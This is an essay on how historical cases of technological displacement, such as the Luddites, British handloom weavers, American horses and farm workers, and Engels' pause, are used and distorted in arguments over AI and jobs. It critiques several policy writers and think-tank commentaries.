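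The Apollo result seems to be that wages are about 6.7 percent lower than they would have been, not that their growth rate fell by 6.7 percent. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Cutting a growth rate of 2 percent a year by 6.7 percent would leave it at almost 1.9 percent, a much smaller loss. They find the largest losses among service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, and none among top earners. Low-wage workers had unusually large raises in the tight labor market after the pandemic, so some of the later slowdown in their wage growth could have happened without AI.

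Experiments show that AI makes workers more productive, but they don't show who benefits. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with an AI assistant. The least experienced agents improved most. Their employer could have used the gain to raise pay, serve more customers or hire fewer agents, and a study of one firm cannot show which most employers will choose. Freelancers have less protection than employees, and those in the occupations most exposed to AI that generates text and images, including some of the best performers, lost both work and earnings after ChatGPT and similar tools appeared.

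### Speed, breadth and refuge

The table compares AI with the historical cases. "Refuge" means the work or income that people (or horses) turned to.

| Case | Duration | Breadth | Refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire croppers | A decade or two after about 1800 | One skilled trade | Unknown |
| British hand spinners | About 60 years from 1770 | One task, but about 8 percent of the population did it | Some weaving and mill work; often husbands' wages or parish relief |
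| Handloom cotton weavers | About 55 years from 1806 | One task | Factories, mostly for younger people; many older weavers stayed |
| British workers in general | About 40 years of slow wage growth from 1790 | A few industries at first | Factories, towns and, later, railways and offices |
| American horses and mules | About 40 years from 1918 | Nearly all their work | Recreation, for far fewer animals |
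| American farm workers | 50 years from 1910, fastest after 1940 | Most farm tasks, one after another | Factories, offices and services |
| Soviet peasants | Under 10 years from 1929 | Farming as a whole, by force | Industry and towns, for those who could leave |
| English villagers under enclosure | Mostly 1750 to the mid-1800s | Common rights on about a fifth of the land | Farm labor for wages; how many went to factories is disputed |
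| AI | 4 years so far; total unknown | Many computer tasks; final breadth unknown | Unknown |

The speed of a decline matters partly because retirement can absorb a slow one, as it could on American farms before 1940. By the same arithmetic, an occupation that no young people enter shrinks by about 9 percent in four years without anyone having to leave early. If AI eliminated half the jobs in an occupation within ten years, retirement would account for only 22 points of the 50-point fall. More than half of the lost jobs would be those of people in mid-career, who have so far kept their jobs even in the most exposed occupations.

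## How the analogies are used in AI policy arguments

Whether governments should help mid-career workers who lose their jobs to AI is partly a political question, so no historical case can settle it. Someone who argues that the government need not protect office workers because farm workers found other jobs is also predicting that office workers will find other jobs, and judging that they should bear the cost while they look. Writers on AI seldom defend that judgment openly, and many simplify the history until their policy seems to follow from it.

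### Four common distortions

Some writers describe a historical change as faster than it was. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's May 2026 summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research says the power loom spread across Britain and ruined the weavers between 1800 and 1820. Most of the looms came later, and the summary's own chart shows the number of handloom weavers falling only from the 1830s. The summary concludes that workers benefit from AI only if it creates new tasks or related work and they have enough power to claim a share of the gains. That conclusion doesn't depend on the dates, because power looms did drive down weavers' pay after 1820.

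The help workers need depends on how quickly their trade declines. If a machine ruins a trade within twenty years, the government mainly has to help the people already in it. But the handloom trade gained 56,000 cotton weavers between 1806 and 1820, while pay was falling. Steering young people into other work might have prevented much of the later misery, if Lancashire had offered any.

Another common mistake is to count benefits to workers' grandchildren as benefits to the workers themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott 2026), a November commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, claims in its headline that "Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". That is true of people born in 1900 compared with people born in 1750, but not of many of the hand spinners, who lost their income and died before wages rose much. The headline recommends no policy, but readers who take it as a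 promise to today's workers will see little need for unemployment benefits or retraining.

Robert Atkinson of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, makes the same mistake with a figure for wage growth. He writes that median wages rose "at least 15 to 20 times", but doesn't say over what period. At 1.5 percent a year, a fifteenfold rise takes about 180 years. The figure is a fair reply to Marx, Atkinson's immediate target, who predicted lasting misery under capitalism. But it doesn't show whether a worker in 1820 was better off than his father, which is the question people raise when they cite Engels' pause.

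Writers also leave out the role of the state. Niall Kishtainy's December 2025 article in the IMF's magazine, a more careful history than most, describes how cheap yarn helped weavers before machines ruined them, and how average wages lagged behind output. Kishtainy dates the recovery to after mid-century, which is somewhat late, since real wages rose by 30 percent between 1830 and 1850. He calls for governments to guide AI so that its benefits are widely shared, and cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's proposal for tools in schools and hospitals that would require more teachers and doctors.

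But Kishtainy also writes that a big difference from the early nineteenth century is that "we now have policy tools to influence the economy", while adding that governments today would need the political will to act. The British government of 1812 lacked a modern welfare state, but it had plenty of other tools. It had blockaded French-controlled ports, banned unions and repealed the old laws protecting woolen workers, and it was about to hang machine-breakers. It had little reason to listen to workers, since few of them could vote. The British case is therefore evidence of what a government may do with its powers when workers have little influence over it.

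The last distortion is to treat one case as a general rule. An opinion piece in the Washington Times (2026) says that before the car, travel by horse was a privilege of people who could afford to keep one. It grants that AI may widen gaps in wealth and opportunity, but says progress has always done so and there is no reason to expect anything different this time. It accuses communities that resist AI of pretending the future will go away. The car benefited its buyers, but that does not show that every new machine will benefit workers.

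Loyola (2025), in *What AI Means for the Future of Work*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, states as a law that technology raises productivity, which raises investment and wages, which raise demand and then employment. Each link has held at some times and failed at others, as British wages before 1830 and American cotton jobs after 1958 show. Loyola expects painful disruptions along the way, but a government that relied on this law would have little reason to prepare for them.

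In *The AI Revolution Will Bring Prosperity*, Solon answers calls for government protection by pointing to the wealth that industry produced, and describes the past as "our only window into the future". But Parliament limited child labor and working hours in British textile mills in the same decades that wages began to rise. Britain is therefore a poor example of what happens when governments leave workers to adjust by themselves, although the timing does not prove that the laws raised wages.

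### The dispute over Engels' pause

James Pethokoukis, an economics writer who usually argues for faster technological progress, told the story of Engels' pause in the Washington Post in August 2025. In his version, British productivity rose while wages stagnated, the early gains went mainly to factory owners, and the Luddites attacked the machines. Britain's leaders pressed ahead anyway, and later generations became rich. Atkinson reads him as fearing that if workers had to wait as long to benefit from AI, politicians would lose patience and slow it down.

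In a December 2025 reply for ITIF, Atkinson called this history "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". He wrote that many prominent economic historians find that wages did not take fifty years to rise, and linked to three publications without naming their authors or dates.

Atkinson quotes Lindert and Williamson's *English Workers' Living Standards during the Industrial Revolution* (1983), which found that material gains after 1820 were even bigger than optimists had claimed. The paper was more than forty years old when he quoted it, and later work also finds gains, but mostly smaller ones. Feinstein's and Allen's estimates are much lower, though Humphries and Weisdorf are more optimistic.

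The quotation also doesn't contradict Pethokoukis, because gains after 1820 came more than fifty years after 1770, the usual starting point for these comparisons. Lindert and Williamson ended by urging historians to study inequality and to ask "could Britain have done better?" People arguing about AI policy might ask the same question, but Atkinson does not mention it.

The second link is to Crafts's 2022 article in *Oxford Economic Papers*, which circulated as a working paper in 2020. Atkinson cites it for the finding that labor's share of income changed little between 1820 and 1870. Crafts's estimates in the 2020 version stop at 1860, but they support the point. Labor's share was 59 percent in 1820 and 60.2 percent in 1860, and most other estimates also show little change.

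The same article supports Pethokoukis on wages. Crafts finds that average real earnings rose by only about 0.2 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. Atkinson is literally correct that wages did not take fifty years to rise, but few workers would have noticed a change that slow. Some workers did much worse. Crafts reports that a handloom weaver's money wage rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830.

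The third link, which Atkinson uses to show that productivity also grew slowly, leads to ITIF's own short note (ITIF 2020). That note summarizes Crafts's working paper, so the reply has two independent sources instead of three. The note acknowledges that wages grew more slowly than output per worker, but the 2025 reply leaves this out. Both texts say that labor productivity growth reached about 0.8 percent a year by 1860, but Crafts's figure for 1830 to 1860 is 0.92 percent. The 0.8 seems to come from his estimate for total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital and land.

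Atkinson adds that war debts and bad harvests held back incomes, and that there was too little new output for either workers or owners to capture. The point about output is the best part of the reply, and Crafts's evidence supports it. But it explains why wages rose slowly, so Atkinson is conceding most of what Pethokoukis said about them. Atkinson also argues that the name should make people suspicious, because nobody should trust Marx or Engels. But the name doesn't affect the quality of the wage and output data behind it.

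Pethokoukis was right that average pay lagged for decades. Atkinson was also right to doubt that factory owners had grown rich at workers' expense, because the rise in profits' share of income came mostly from landowners' share.

Atkinson concludes that legislators should promote AI instead of slowing it. The British evidence gives this little support, because Crafts warns that the Industrial Revolution is no template for a fast labor-saving technology, and his warning applies to optimists as much as to pessimists.

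### One lag, several policies

Pethokoukis used the Engels' pause analogy again in early 2026, more optimistically. *The pause before the gale*, an issue of his newsletter *Faster, Please!*, described the likely next five years as "an Engels' Pause in a minor key". Entry-level jobs might become scarcer and many workers' wages might lag behind productivity, but he called this period a bridge to strong wage growth, faster drug discovery and better education. On this reading, the right response is patience. His evidence that these gains will come includes a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI investment would add a little over 0.4 percentage points to American growth in 2026 and 2027. That would be useful, but it does not show that strong wage growth will follow.

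*Position* (2026), a paper on AI's economic risks, uses the same lag to support a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. It argues that wages stagnated in the age of the power loom, even as productivity rose, because workers lacked bargaining power, so governments cannot count on AI's gains reaching workers by themselves. It cites Allen for this explanation, but Allen blamed a shortage of capital. If wages recover only once investors have built enough capital, a tax that discourages investment in AI could prolong the stagnation. The case for taxing AI and sharing the money is stronger if weak bargaining power is the problem, because waiting for more investment may not help.

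People can also use the lag to argue for slowing AI down. If displaced workers take decades to recover, slower change would let more of them reach retirement in their own occupations, though everyone else would wait longer for cheaper services. Atkinson says that activists use the story this way but names none of them. The only current writer criticized in the reply for repeating the story is Pethokoukis, who wants faster growth.

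A writer for National Review accepts that British workers may have waited decades for better living standards and that whole occupations disappeared, but still expects AI to benefit typical workers. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* concludes from the Industrial Revolution that institutions matter more than technology and that people need to learn how to use AI. These writers mostly agree that there was a lag before workers benefited. They differ on what caused it, on how much weight to give the people who lived through it, and in their views of government.

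Newer research is also used to support opposing policy views. MIT Stone Center's *New Work in the Age of AI Doesn't Need a Government Planner* (2026) is a notice about a blog post of that name by Pethokoukis, which drew on work by the economist David Autor and others. The center's own summary of the weavers' history instead leans toward deliberately creating new tasks for workers. Evidence that new kinds of work appear doesn't settle which view is right, because it doesn't show whether enough would appear without help.

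### "Luddite" as a dismissal

Calling people Luddites can make a demand about pay or working conditions look like an objection to technology in general. Any evidence that technology made people richer then seems to answer the demand. Passey (2026), in *Time to open our eyes about AI*, objects that the word has become a term of mockery, although the real Luddites faced a government that restricted their right to bargain together. Passey is right about this, but exaggerates in writing that displaced workers had no safety net at all, because parishes paid relief to the poor.

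In *Luddite's lament*, Pethokoukis (2025) applied the Luddite label to Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and called his criticism of AI a "screed". Pethokoukis noted that in 2019 Hawley had complained that American innovation was too shallow and had asked for cures for diseases and travel to the stars. But a person can want more ambitious technology and still object to how companies use a particular technology.

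In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, Bateman and Merchant (2026) use "Luddite" approvingly. Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI and thinks employers are using it as leverage to make jobs less skilled and less secure. As with the original Luddites, this account fits workers bargaining over pay and conditions better than workers whose whole trade a machine can take over.

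The most pointed use of the Luddite comparison is in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI* (Goedecke, 2026). Goedecke, a software engineer, argues that programmers resemble the mechanics who built the power looms, not the weavers who lost work to them. In his view, programmers have no right to complain about AI automating their work, because they spent decades automating typing pools and travel agencies. He adds that the mechanics suffered a similar fate about fifty years after the Luddites, when better machines let boys and laborers do their work. The resulting dispute led to a lockout of British engineering workers in 1852.

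The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair when a programmer objects only to AI that writes code. But typists had good reason to ask for notice, severance pay or help finding other work, and programmers can ask for the same things without claiming that nobody should automate their jobs. To judge such a demand, people need to know what it would cost employers and customers and whether it would shut out newcomers, and they can't learn either from British wages in 1830.

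### Predicting the backlash

In *Not Letting AI Master Us*, MacLean (2025) writes that optimists like to point out that being a Luddite has seldom worked, and complains that they leave out the human toll. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, from June 2026, bases a forecast on the same observation. It begins with Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice who unsuccessfully urged the city's ruler to act against the printing press in the 1470s. It then tells the story of the Luddites and predicts that economic opposition to AI will also be noisy and "ultimately fruitless".

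The article includes the wage lag and gives a roughly correct figure of 12,000 soldiers, but it gets the machines wrong. In its account, Ned Ludd smashed knitting frames that would have made his training worthless, but his training consisted of learning to use such a frame. As an example of an attack on new machinery, it describes masked men breaking five stocking frames at the house of George Ball, a framework knitter near Nottingham, but that type of machine was already about two hundred years old.

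Transformer's explanation for the Luddites' defeat is also doubtful. It argues that far more people stood to gain from industry than to lose, and that the winners ignored the losers. Cheaper cloth did benefit people at the time, but Transformer itself accepts that living standards hardly rose in the three decades before the 1840s. Many of the winners had not yet been born. Most people alive at the time could not vote, so Parliament never had to find out which side they supported.

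The article acknowledges that lawyers, doctors and writers have much more political influence than croppers had. A reader commenting below it adds that displaced workers recover only if new sectors need them and the gains reach them, and doubts that either will happen this time. The forecast also sets a very high standard for success by saying that few groups have ever blocked a technology entirely and forever. Wiltshire's cloth finishers kept machinery out for years, long enough to matter to a man near the end of his working life. The article's policy advice is useful mainly to governments deciding whether they can ignore the opposition, and the Luddites are weak evidence on that question.

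Sterri and Skjelbred draw nearly the opposite lesson in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They are worried about human extinction, not wages, and want a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI. Other philosophers had proposed using AI accidents to win public support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred think a suitable accident might come too late or never, so they propose using anger over lost jobs instead. They cite the Luddites as evidence that displacement produces such anger. They argue that if AI eliminated jobs quickly in many countries, labor movements could demand a ban together, and employers who felt threatened might join them.

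The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. When they disappear gradually, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers tend to blame themselves for not keeping up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labor protections or a basic income. They write that workers "need to feel the pain". They admit that this is ethically dubious, and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or give skilled people a motive to misuse AI. The plan might also fail if the public learned that some of its supporters had encouraged the job losses.

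The paper defends allowing the harm on the grounds that people usually accept automation because it benefits almost everyone in the long run. This again treats workers and their descendants as the same people, although many hand spinners never benefited. It also fits badly with the plan's goal, because a permanent ban would cut off much of the later benefit that is supposed to justify the harm. That leaves preventing extinction as the plan's only justification.

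The history offers little support for the plan. The Luddites could not get a law to bind all the hosiers in one English trade, and the government sent troops against them. The Swing riots spread across 45 counties but did not cross national borders. Any job losses from AI have also been gradual so far, which Sterri and Skjelbred consider bad for organizing. They have come mostly through reduced hiring of young people, who have no workplace in which to organize if they were never hired.

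### Do the analogies change policy or opinion?

Officials and their advisers use these comparisons. Earlier British and OECD reports on the future of work relied on short, reassuring histories. According to *Position*, a recent White House report likened AI to the Industrial Revolution in scale. The paper treats this as a sign that Engels' pause could recur, but two technologies can have equally large effects and still take different amounts of time to benefit workers.

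One section of Rinehart's (2026) June 11 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee uses historical analogies more carefully, sorting technologies by how they affect growth. Some resemble the light bulb, which raised output per hour as it spread but did not permanently speed up growth. Others force whole industries to reorganize, or make it easier to discover new things. This approach has an advantage over picking a single case because people have to ask which kind of technology AI is before using history to forecast its effects. But it covers only productivity, so it does not settle who would receive the gains.

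None of this shows that a historical comparison changed a law or a vote, and there is little evidence of such influence. A witness may choose a historical example to support a policy they already favor, and a senator may already agree with both. In August 2026 Pethokoukis wrote in Faster, Please! that he had doubted the government would delay AI for reasons that included political polarization, competition with China and the attempts he had seen to regulate social media. He then wondered whether warnings from company heads, opposition to data centers, a hack at OpenAI and open letters from the industry might cause a slowdown after all. Neither list included Engels' pause or the Luddites, although he had written about both.

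The experiments in which historical analogies swayed Americans were about foreign policy, not AI and jobs. Researchers could run a similar test by telling some people about the farmhands and others about the horses, then asking both groups whether they would support a tax on AI.
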